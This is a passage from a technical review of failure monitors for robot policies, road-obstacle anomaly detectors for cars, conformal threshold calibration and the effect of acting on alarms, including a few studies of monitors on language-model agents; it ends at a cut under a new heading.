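Penalised detection time measures how early a monitor catches failures. It is the average share of a failed run that passes before the alarm, with a missed failure counted as 1. A monitor that raises alarms 20%, 30% and 50% of the way through three failed runs and misses a fourth has a penalised detection time of (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. This time is summarised over all useful thresholds, together with the share of alarms that are correct, so that a monitor cannot do well by raising an alarm at the start of every run.

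By this measure, the combination helped only one of the two policies. With the X-VLA policy in simulation, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.27 for plan consistency alone. With π0.5 on six real tasks, the combination and plan consistency alone both averaged 0.31, but the combination had lower average precision (0.77 against 0.83). On a kitchen task, the feature distance performed poorly, and including it lowered average precision from 0.99 to 0.74.

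Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. FIPER can miss these failures too. When a robot reaches for the wrong object in a familiar scene, its features can look normal and its plans can agree perfectly with one another.

### Predicting where a plan leads

A scene can look fine just before the robot makes a movement that will ruin the task, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores the expected result of each plan before the robot carries it out.

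ReAP trains a detector on camera images of successful and failed runs. The detector learns to output 0 throughout a successful run and a score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so early images from failed runs, which often look normal, get low targets. A second component uses the robot's planned movements and the detector's internal summary of the current scene to predict what that summary will be after the robot has moved. The detector then scores the predicted summary as if it came from a real image. ReAP raises an alarm if the score for either the current or the predicted scene is too high.

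Liu and colleagues tested whether the prediction depends on the plan. When they swapped in a plan from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. It was 60% when they set all planned movements to zero during training and testing.

In simulation with OpenVLA, ReAP's first alarm in a failed run came on average 33% of the way through, compared with 64% for the better version of SAFE and 81% for FIPER. These averages count missed failures as 100%. Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP live on a real arm in three tasks, but its alarms did not change what the robot did.

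ReAP receives the images and the planned movements but not the written instruction. If two tins stand on a table and the instruction specifies one of them, a smooth grasp of the wrong tin gives ReAP the same input as a correct grasp in a run where the instruction specified that tin. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek are more likely to detect this mistake because the policy features they use are computed from the instruction as well as the images. They would still need similar mistakes in their training data, and the features would have to reflect the mismatch between the grasp and the instruction.

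### Are examples of failure worth collecting?

Gu and colleagues and Park and colleagues both trained their monitors on failed runs, but they also gave failed runs to the novelty-based monitors they compared against. Those monitors scored each step by how much closer it was to past failures than to past successes. The results therefore show that a trained classifier uses failure data better than a distance-based score does, but not how well a monitor can do without failure data.

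Liu and colleagues provide a more useful comparison, which includes logpZO and FIPER, two methods based on detecting departures from successful runs. The table shows balanced accuracy in simulation, using whichever version of SAFE did better in each column.

| Monitor | Trained on failures | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | No | 0.531 | 0.862 | 0.775 | 0.561 |
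| FIPER | No | 0.808 | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.597 |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.687 | 0.871 | 0.668 | 0.636 |
| ReAP | Yes | 0.770 | 0.865 | 0.785 | 0.779 |

FIPER, which uses no examples of failure, was the most accurate monitor with two of the four policies. With π0, the monitors were about equally accurate. ReAP had a large lead only with Fast-WAM. On the real arm, ReAP tied with FIPER at 0.80 on picking up cubes and scored 0.90 to logpZO's 0.89 on stacking plates.

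The case for collecting failed runs is stronger when the warning has to come early or the robot will face new tasks. FIPER's accuracy with OpenVLA is less useful if the alarm comes when the run is four-fifths over. For new tasks, the best evidence comes from Hide-and-Seek and VLA-Tug, which generally beat distance scores by more on new tasks than on familiar ones. On familiar tasks, a Mahalanobis distance that used failed runs gave more timely warnings than VLA-Tug in four of six settings.

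The time a monitor takes to run also matters. Liu and colleagues timed most of these monitors with π0.5, which takes 67 milliseconds to produce a plan. The time for VLA-FAIL comes from its own paper, which used a different graphics processor.

| Monitor | Data it learns from | Time added per plan | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successes and failures | Under 1 ms | Kinds absent from its training runs |
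| logpZO | Successes | 10 ms | Mistakes in familiar scenes |
| STAC | Successes | 157 ms | Steady, consistent mistakes |
| FIPER | Successes | 158 ms | Those with only one of its two warning signs |
| VLA-FAIL | The policy's training data and some successes | 1–3 ms | Confident stopping, ignored instructions |
| ReAP | Successes and failures | 14 ms | Wrong choices that only the instruction reveals |

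Accuracy figures from different papers are not directly comparable. On the same ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 82% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones for the simpler version of SAFE, while Liu and colleagues measured 69%. Each team collected its own runs, and the two set thresholds for different false-alarm rates. The gap of 9 to 13 points is larger than most of the differences between monitors within either paper.

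## Can a car detect an obstacle it was never taught to recognise?

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). A novelty score averaged over a whole image can miss small objects, so researchers who work on road obstacles compute a score for every pixel of a camera image or every point of a laser scan. These scores form a heat map of how unfamiliar each part of the scene looks.

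### How a mattress becomes road

Most of these detectors build on semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a class. Many of these networks are trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs with 19 classes such as road, car and person. For each pixel, the network outputs one number per class, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. No output stands for "something else", so every pixel of a mattress on the road gets one of the 19 labels.

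Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that the wrong label often comes with high confidence. The same happens with laser scans. Nekrasov and colleagues' network confidently labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show an example in which a network labelled an armchair as part of the road. The second mistake is more dangerous, because a car would brake for a vehicle but would keep driving if it took the obstacle for road.

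### Scoring one pixel

A function called softmax turns the network's outputs, known as logits, into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the output for class k. Three common novelty scores need only these outputs:

- **Maximum softmax:** 1 − (largest probability)
- **Maximum logit:** −(largest output)
- **Energy:** −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three classes outputs 3 for road, 1 for car and 0 for person at a pixel on the mattress. At a pixel on ordinary tarmac, all three outputs are 6 higher.

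| | Mattress pixel | Tarmac pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (road, car, person) | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 6 |
| Probabilities | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| Maximum softmax score | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Maximum logit score | −3 | −9 |
| Energy | −3.17 | −9.17 |

Both pixels get the label "road" and the same softmax score, because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. The other two scores also depend on how large the outputs are, and the outputs tend to be larger for familiar things. With a threshold of −5, either score would flag the mattress but not the tarmac.

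The scores can also move in opposite directions. If all three outputs at the mattress pixel were 3, the maximum logit score would stay at −3. The softmax score would rise to 0.667, making the pixel look stranger, while the energy would drop to −4.10, making it look more familiar.

PixOOD, as described in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026), also uses the network's features. A large pretrained network computes features for each small patch of the image, and PixOOD stores 1,000 typical feature vectors for each class. For each class, it combines a new patch's distance to the nearest stored vector with the output for that class, then looks up what share of the class's training patches fitted as badly or worse. The novelty score is 1 minus the highest share, so a patch with a share of 3% for road and less for every other class scores 0.97.

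### Training with pasted objects

PixOOD learns only from ordinary street scenes, but many other detectors also train on examples of strange objects. In a method called outlier exposure, engineers cut objects out of a general photo collection, paste them into street scenes and train the network to give them high scores. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the usual loss for a detector that uses energy:

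- loss for a familiar pixel = max(0, E − m_in)²
- loss for a pasted pixel = max(0, m_out − E)²

E is the pixel's energy, and the designer chooses the limits m_in and m_out. With m_in = −8 and m_out = −4, the tarmac pixel above adds no loss, because its energy of −9.17 is below −8. A pasted pixel with an energy of −6 adds a loss of 4, which training reduces by raising the pixel's energy.

The network may learn to detect unusual textures instead of obstacles. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that such detectors overlook familiar things in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the driving lane. They made over 6,000 extra training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes photographs onto the road. Training on these images raised average precision from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, a test set of 60 photographs. Some of this small gain may come from having more training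 data. RoadAnomaly also shows things like animals and rocks, so it is not a direct test of misplaced cones.

### Scoring whole regions

When a detector scores each pixel separately, the heat map tends to be speckled. Newer segmentation networks such as Mask2Former instead output a set of masks, typically 100, each covering a region and carrying its own class probabilities. A strange object shows up as a place that no confident mask covers. For each confident mask, the detector computes

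score = 1 − (how strongly the mask covers the pixel) × (confidence in the mask's class)

and keeps the lowest result. Suppose the network is 90% confident that a mask is road. A tarmac pixel that the mask covers with a strength of 0.98 scores 0.12, while a mattress pixel with a strength of 0.1 scores 0.91.

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, added a second step to Maskomaly, a detector of this kind. Their software fills in the outline of the road and treats every hole in the road mask as a possible obstacle. Ordinary cars leave holes too, so the software uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, to compare each hole with the 19 known classes, and dismisses the hole if one of them matches strongly. The method needs no new training, but it relies on the 20th mask always being the road,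 which Yan and Elger found by inspecting one particular network. Anyone using another network would have to find its road mask first.

### What counts as an anomaly

The benchmarks for these detectors define an anomaly in different ways.

| Benchmark | Data | What counts | What the scoring ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Photographs of German streets | Objects placed on the road, plus children and bicycles | Everything off the road |
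| Fishyscapes | Relabelled Lost and Found images, and Cityscapes images with pasted objects | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes | Unclear regions |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 photographs from the web | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the picture | Background such as mountains and water |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 photographs, some at night or in snow | Any object on the road ahead | Everything off the road |
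| STU | Laser scans and eight cameras, clear weather | Dangerous objects absent from the training data | Points beyond 50 metres, objects with fewer than five points |
| DriveOSS | Laser scans and six cameras, including night, rain and snow | Objects outside 19 known classes, on or right beside the road | Fixtures such as benches and bus shelters |

SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track and an obstacle track. A cow in a field beside the road would count only in the anomaly track. The obstacle track is closer to what a car needs, because a car should stop for a solid object whether or not it belongs to a known class. But Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that are also anomalies, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, so the track does not test whether a detector also catches familiar objects.

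### Progress on camera images

The table shows results on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. The last two rows come from Mu and colleagues and the others from Yan and Elger.

| Method | Approach | Average precision | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Network outputs only | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| Maximum logit | Network outputs only | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| PEBAL | Energy, pasted objects | 58.8% | 4.8% |
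| RPL | Extra network, pasted objects | 70.6% | 2.5% |
| Yan and Elger | Masks, road outline, CLIP | 75.0% | 11.2% |
| LARAD | Masks, pasted and moved objects | 77.8% | 11.6% |
| PixOOD | Feature distance | 93.6% | 0.5% |

The improvement is large, but the ranking depends on the measure. Yan and Elger's method has higher average precision than RPL, but it produces over four times as many false positives when both are set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. The Fishyscapes benchmark scores roughly 1.7 million pixels per image, of which about 4,800 belong to anomalies. At the 95% setting, RPL would wrongly flag around 43,000 pixels per image, and Yan and Elger's method around 190,000.

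The two papers report 69.4% and 46.0% for the same detector, Mask2Anomaly, under the same benchmark name, so small differences in such tables mean little. Scores on synthetic tests can also be misleadingly high. RPL's average precision is 92.5% on the Fishyscapes images with pasted objects, but Yan and Elger attribute such detectors' strong results there to training on pasted objects.

No detector leads on every benchmark. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where the objects are often large, PixOOD reaches only 68.9%, while LARAD reaches 96.6%. Mu and colleagues say LARAD scores lower on Lost and Found because it relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small objects.

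### Laser scans

A laser scanner works in the dark, but it records few points on a small object. A typical anomaly in the STU dataset covers fewer than 50 of the about 100,000 points in a scan. Nekrasov and colleagues applied methods from camera images to STU. The best method, an ensemble of three networks, had an average precision of 5.2%, while maximum logit reached 1.0%.

The comparison with cameras makes these results look worse than they are, because a random score has an average precision equal to the share of anomalies in the data, and that share is lower in STU. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), 87,499 of the roughly 194 million points in STU's validation set are anomalous, or 0.045%. On the Fishyscapes images, the share is about 0.28%. The ensemble's average precision on the validation set was 6.9%, about 150 times better than chance, while maximum softmax on Fishyscapes was about 21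 times better. Still, catching 95% of the anomalous points in STU's test set with the ensemble would mean wrongly flagging 58% of the ordinary ones.

Pasting objects into laser scans is difficult because the spacing of the points depends on distance and every object blocks the view behind it. Li and colleagues instead raised random patches of road in the scans into bumps and trained their detector, NDP, to flag them. NDP reached an average precision of 61.3% on STU's test set, with a false-positive rate of 3.3% at a detection rate of 95%.

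Most of this gain seems to come from the bumps. NDP reached 74.2% on the validation set. Training only on leftover objects that the usual classes exclude, such as rubbish bins and parking meters, gave 2.1%. NDP still reached 58.7% without the learned adjustment for rare and common classes that it is named after.

NDP does less well at finding whole objects. STU counts an object as found if the predicted and true regions overlap by at least half. NDP found 26% of the objects in the test set, about the same as maximum logit. But it made far fewer false detections, which is an improvement for a car that should not brake without reason. The overlap rule may be too strict, since a badly outlined obstacle can still be a good reason to brake.

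Results are worse on the newer benchmark in *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), although it did not test NDP. The detector with the highest average precision, 12.6%, had to flag every ordinary point to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. LIDO, from *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026), had an average precision of only 4.4% but flagged 33% of ordinary points at the same detection rate.

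Yan and colleagues also tested the detectors' decisions by setting each threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous points in one part of the data, then applying it to another part. LIDO did best, but of all the points that were either anomalous or flagged by it, only 1.1% were both. It also relabelled so many ordinary points as anomalies that its accuracy on the known classes, measured by the same kind of overlap, fell from 41% to 23%.

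### From flagged pixels to an object

Braking depends on whether there is an object ahead, so the system has to group the flagged pixels. NDP clusters flagged points that lie close together. For camera images, *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single threshold often fails, because a threshold low enough to capture the whole object also flags patches of harmless background, and raising it to remove the background leaves holes in the object.

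OoDDINO first uses an object detector to draw boxes around suspicious objects, then sets separate thresholds inside and outside the boxes. Liu and colleagues tested it on SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly, but not on Fishyscapes. Mu and colleagues list its average precision on the obstacle track as 94.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.05% at 95% detection. It needs a second large model, which Mu and colleagues consider too slow for a car. If the detector draws no box around an obstacle, OoDDINO may miss it, because the threshold is stricter outside the boxes.

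An object should also stay in the heat map from one frame to the next. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measure the share of an obstacle's pixels that a detector flags in every frame of a clip. They combine this with the same measure for the background, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything. On recordings from China that averaged almost 1,200 frames, their best detector scored 8.3 out of 100 and the next best scored 1.9.

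That detector, CC-SAM2, processes several frames together, but this did not always help. On a set of shorter clips, CC-SAM2 scored 43.3, while maximum logit applied to one frame at a time scored 60.2. Giving CC-SAM2 eight frames instead of two lowered its average precision from 65% to 17%. Rai and colleagues suspect that the frames, about a third of a second apart, differed too much.

Requiring an alarm in several consecutive frames would filter out brief errors but delay the response. At 25 frames a second, waiting for five frames takes about 0.2 seconds, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. A strange-looking patch of tarmac may still set off a false alarm in every frame until the car has passed it.

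### Seeing far enough, fast enough

The number of laser points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. An object that returns 40 points at 25 metres returns about 10 at 50 metres and two or three at 100. Nekrasov and colleagues limited STU to 50 metres because some of their training data had no labels beyond that distance. A car at motorway speed may need 75 metres to stop, so a good result on STU is more relevant to city streets than to motorways. Mosco and colleagues' detector remained uncertain at long range and at boundaries such as the edge between road and pavement.

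The car also covers some of the distance while the computer processes each image. The original PixOOD took 235 milliseconds per image on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots, even with a smaller network and reduced images. A car at 15 metres per second travels 3.5 metres in that time. De Martino and colleagues found that most of the delay came from computing the scores on the main processor. They moved this step to the graphics processor, replaced much of the calculation with stored tables, and compiled the whole program for the hardware. These changes cut the time to 13 milliseconds, or 75 images a second, above their target of 25.

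That speed applies to images 640 pixels wide. Their main accuracy result on Lost and Found, an average precision of 87.5%, comes from images 2,048 pixels wide, so the two figures are not for the same system. In their tests on railway scenes, reducing the width from 896 to 640 pixels lowered average precision from 47% to 40%.

Laser detectors are also nearly fast enough for practical use. LIDO takes 68 milliseconds per scan on a powerful desktop graphics card. Yan and colleagues report that computing a score from the outputs of an existing segmentation network adds at most a quarter of a millisecond, so segmentation takes nearly all the time.

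### Strange things that do not matter

The 87.5% also depends on scoring only the road. When de Martino and colleagues scored the full image, average precision fell to 0.2% and the false-positive rate at 95% detection rose from 2% to 70%. The detector had flagged large parts of the surroundings. This is hard to reconcile with PixOOD's 93.6% on Fishyscapes, a benchmark that normally scores about four-fifths of each image. The 93.6% may come from an evaluation restricted to the road.

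A car could apply the same restriction using a map or its own estimate of where the road is. But the benchmark's road region comes from human labels, while the car's estimate could be wrong. If the segmentation network labels a mattress near the kerb as pavement, the restriction could remove a correct alarm.

Some strange objects are harmless. DriveOSS puts cardboard boxes, foam blocks and metal barriers in the same anomaly class, although hitting an empty box is very different from hitting a barrier. A novelty score does not measure an object's weight or hardness. Braking hard for every flagged object could cause a rear-end collision over a piece of foam, so the car needs a way to judge how dangerous the object is, or a milder response such as slowing down.

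The detectors in this section all processed recorded images or scans, so nobody measured whether a car would have stopped in time. de Martino and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and energy use, and left the response to other safety software. The Volkswagen test in a German parking lot connected a novelty alarm to an emergency stop, but only in one staged scene. None of the benchmarks in the table above counts avoided collisions or needless stops per hour of driving.

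## How is the threshold chosen, and what does it guarantee?

The simplest threshold is a high percentile of the scores from normal operation, such as the 99th percentile that Richter and Roy used. But a network tends to fit its training data better than new data, so a percentile of the training scores is often too low, and the alarm goes off more often than planned. A percentile is also a rough estimate when there are few scores.

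### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction corrects for both problems. The designer sets aside some successful runs, which the monitor does not train on, and computes one score for each. With n of these calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the robot completes another successful run, that run's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks from 96th to 100th, which has a 5% probability.

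This argument works for any score, good or bad. It assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new run and the calibration runs were equally likely to come in any order. This assumption holds if all the runs come independently from the same conditions, but not if the calibration runs took place in daylight and the new one takes place at night.

By the same formula, a 5% target requires at least 19 successful runs and a 1% target requires 99. With fewer, k is larger than n and the threshold becomes infinite, so the alarm never goes off. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) had only five calibration runs for each test on real robot arms, so they had to aim for a false-alarm rate of 50% instead of 10%. They report no false-alarm rate for those tests.

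The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, note that the rate for any one set follows a beta distribution. For 99 runs and a 5% target, there is a 44% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and about a 9% chance that it is above 8%. Podolinsky and colleagues saw this variation when they set thresholds for a 20% target in 14 tests. On familiar tasks the false-alarm rate averaged 19.2%, but only 8 of the 14 thresholds met the target. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports the same problem and proposes a different kind of bound, PAC-Bayes, which lets the designer choose how small the chance of a bad threshold should be.

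### One threshold for a whole run

A monitor computes a score at every step, so it can raise a false alarm at any step. If each of 50 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful runs would contain at least one. Scores from neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

One solution is to represent each calibration run by its highest score. The alarm goes off during a run exactly when the run's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the rank formula limits false alarms over the whole run. Römer and colleagues call this approach simple but conservative. If scores normally peak while the gripper closes, the threshold has to be above those peaks, and the monitor may fail to flag a score that is suspiciously high for an arm crossing empty space.

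*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the run:

threshold at step t = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that step, and hₜ is larger where those runs vary more. To set hₜ, the software measures how far each calibration run rises above the average at each step, in units of the normal spread at that step. It takes the largest value from each run and applies the rank formula to these values. If the result is 3, the threshold is 0.35 at a step where the average is 0.2 and the spread is 0.05, and 0.8 at a later step where the average is 0.5 and the spread is 0.1. A score of 0.5 would set off the alarm at the first step but not at the second. Each run still contributes a single number, so the limit on false alarms covers the whole run.

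Setting a separate percentile for each step would bring back the original problem. Liu and colleagues tried both approaches when designing ReAP, and three ways of aligning runs of different lengths: by step number, by the share of the run completed, and by stage. A robot has to estimate the share completed mid-run because it does not know when the run will end. Because either of ReAP's two scores can set off the alarm, two 5% thresholds can produce false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. ThriftyDAgger had the same problem with its intervention budget.

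### Misses and unfamiliar conditions

A threshold calibrated on successful runs, like a plain percentile, limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not limit misses. Even a monitor that outputs one random number per run would meet a 5% false-alarm target. It would raise an alarm in 5% of runs, whether they succeeded or failed, and so miss 95% of failures.

The limit on false alarms can also fail in new conditions, which the monitor is meant to detect. In *SAFE*'s tests on new tasks, the monitor exceeded its false-alarm target on three of five benchmarks. With the same thresholds, Podolinsky and colleagues got 19.2% false alarms on familiar tasks and 37.2% on new ones. New conditions can also lower the scores and cause misses, as plain indoor scenes did with Chen and colleagues' autoencoder.

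### Calibrating on failures

A designer can limit misses by applying the rank formula to scores from failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, show that limiting misses to 5% takes at least 20 examples of failure, and in practice about 30 to avoid many needless alarms.

In a test on simulated robot grasps, the monitor used a network's estimate of the chance that a grasp would succeed. At a 5% miss rate, it raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps, and at a 10% miss rate, on 4%. When the researchers replaced the estimate with random numbers, the limit on misses still held, but the monitor raised false alarms on more than 90% of good grasps. In a driver-warning test that used 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration, the false alarm rate was mostly below 1%. In both tests, the researchers shuffled the data and split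 it at random, which guarantees exchangeability, so the results don't show whether the limit would hold in a new city or warehouse.

Luo and colleagues also point out that misses may come in clusters. This hardly matters to a driver who will face one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but it matters to a company with a large fleet, because the same fog could cause many misses on the same day.

Showing with high confidence that one particular threshold is good takes more data. Luo and colleagues' formula requires 461 failures to show with 90% confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of failures, even if it catches all 461. Their formula is loose, though. If the designer fixes the threshold in advance, catching 45 failures out of 45 is enough, because a monitor that misses 5% of failures would catch all 45 less than 10% of the time.

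Feldman and colleagues set the alarm threshold using as few as 25 failures. A person watches a robot's runs, possibly in simulation, and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The software stores the robot's state at that moment. In later runs, it raises an alarm when the robot's current state is within a set distance of any stored state. The same stored states are used to calibrate that distance, so no separate calibration data is needed. With 25 states, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is about 4%. An alarm at the moment of failure counts as a catch, although it may be too late to help. Feldman and colleagues suggest storing a state from several steps before the failure instead.

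Podolinsky and colleagues tried to limit false alarms and late alarms at the same time. Their software tests 181 possible thresholds and accepts those that meet both limits with 90% confidence. If none does, it gives no threshold. In each of the 14 tests, they calibrated on 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the software never found an acceptable threshold. With a 20% limit, it found one in 7 tests, and could then guarantee only that the monitor would catch at least 35% of failures in time. The table compares these thresholds with ordinary ones based on each run's highest score.

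| Method and false-alarm target | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 53.4% | 35.3% |
| Highest score, 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 72.9% | 61.8% |
| Both limits, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 58.1% | 37.0% |

On new tasks, the joint method stayed within its 20% limit in 5 of 7 tests, while the ordinary thresholds did so in 3 of 14. Most of this advantage seems to come from caution, because the joint method with a 20% limit performs much like an ordinary threshold with a 10% target. An engineer who expects unfamiliar tasks could get a similar safety margin by using an ordinary threshold with a stricter target.

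### When failures are rare

When few runs fail, most alarms can be false, as with rare obstacles in camera frames. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 20 of them fail. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures raises 18 correct alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 5% of the 980 successful runs, it adds 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on the break-even false-alarm rate, above which needless stops do more harm than the monitor prevents.

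Podolinsky and colleagues write the calculation as a formula:

share of alarms that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the share of runs that fail, the share of failures the monitor catches, and its false-alarm rate. For the thresholds that limited false alarms to 20% and caught at least 35% of failures in time, the calculated guarantee was that at least 71% of alarms would be correct. But more than half of the calibration runs were failures. If only 2% of runs failed, the same formula would give a guaranteed minimum of 3.4%.

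Improving the policy increases the share of alarms that are false. If a better policy fails in 5 of 1,000 runs and the monitor's error rates stay the same, the monitor raises about 50 false alarms and 4 or 5 correct ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but it requires at least 99 successful calibration runs, and the higher threshold would probably miss more failures.

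### When the policy, the camera or the season changes

Jadhav and colleagues measured how thresholds hold up as conditions change. In simulation, they dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera and imitated wear, and gave the monitor no information about the changes. On one set of tasks, moving the camera by just 3 centimetres and turning it by 3 degrees raised the policy's failure rate from 26% to 47%. Across six sets of tasks, *SAFE*'s fixed thresholds, which were set for a 10% false-alarm rate, produced rates between 8.2% and 23.2%.

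None of these tests tracked a robot across seasons. The closest evidence is from Stocco and Calzana, whose monitor's false-alarm rate more than doubled in simulated weather.

Changing the policy can shift the scores and also make them worse at separating failures from successes. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, switching to another task or policy version partway through. Before the switch, the monitor ranked failures above successes with an AUROC of 0.62, which was already weak. Afterwards the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to chance. Choosing a new threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

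One way to prepare a threshold for changed conditions is to calibrate it on altered runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to *SAFE*'s data. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught and has a maximum of 1. On a real arm with the policy π0, adding altered runs to the calibration data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, and adding them to the training data as well raised it to 0.54. But most runs in that test failed, so an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, using altered runs for both training and calibration scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for an alarm in every run.

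Another approach is to let the threshold adjust itself. Jadhav and colleagues change it after every successful run:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (A − 0.1)

A is 1 if the run set off an alarm and 0 if it did not. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Nine successes without an alarm therefore cancel one false alarm, which keeps the long-run false-alarm rate near 10%. The proof limits the gap between the actual rate and 10% to at most 21 divided by the number of successes, which is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100.

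In simulation, the false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% over all conditions, but between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. Adjusting the threshold only after successful runs was also important. When the researchers adjusted it after every run, correct alarms raised it too, and the share of failures caught on one set of tasks fell from 94% to 29%.

To repair the ranking, their monitor also relearns its last layer from the outcome of every run. On the real-arm recordings, this raised the AUROC after a switch from 0.54 to 0.66. In the first ten runs after a switch, however, the updated monitor did no better than the fixed one. Before any switch, it did worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.62 for the fixed monitor.

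A self-adjusting threshold can also hide a slow fault. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that a monitor designed to tolerate harmless drift will also tolerate a fault that looks like it, while its false-alarm rate stays exactly on target. For example, if a gripper is wearing out, the scores of successful runs may slowly rise and raise the threshold. By the time the gripper starts dropping things, a score that would once have set off the alarm may count as normal.

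Learning from outcomes is also harder once alarms trigger a handover. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor only recorded its alarms, so every run continued and its outcome was known. When a gate hands control to a fallback, nobody learns whether the policy would have succeeded and the alarm was false. Letting the policy continue after some alarms would provide the missing outcomes, but this is reasonable only where a failure would do little damage.

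## Does acting on the alarm improve the outcome?

An alarm is useful only if responding to it leads to a better outcome than letting the policy continue. Even an accurate monitor can fail to improve the outcome if its alarm comes too late to save the task or if the fallback cannot fix the problem. A false alarm can also spoil a run that would have succeeded.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, gave several agents a monitor that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the monitor put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read. One agent's success rate on a set of questions fell from 64% to below 39% with either intervention.

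Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with a simple sum:

change in success rate = (failure rate × recovery rate) − (success rate × disruption rate)

The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that become successes when the monitor is in use, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that become failures. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time without the monitor. Its recovery rate was 12% and its disruption rate was 56%, so the monitor raised its success rate by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. If an agent with the same two rates failed half the time without the monitor, using it would lower the success rate by 22 percentage points.

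Calibrating a failure score does not necessarily improve the decisions based on it. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual failure rate, so that, for example, 70% of situations that score 0.7 end in failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), which also studies language-model agents, calibrating a score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve decisions. Among situations with a failure score above 0.7, the best choice was to intervene in 46% and to give up in 48%, and the score did not separate the two groups.

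### Trying both choices from the same moment

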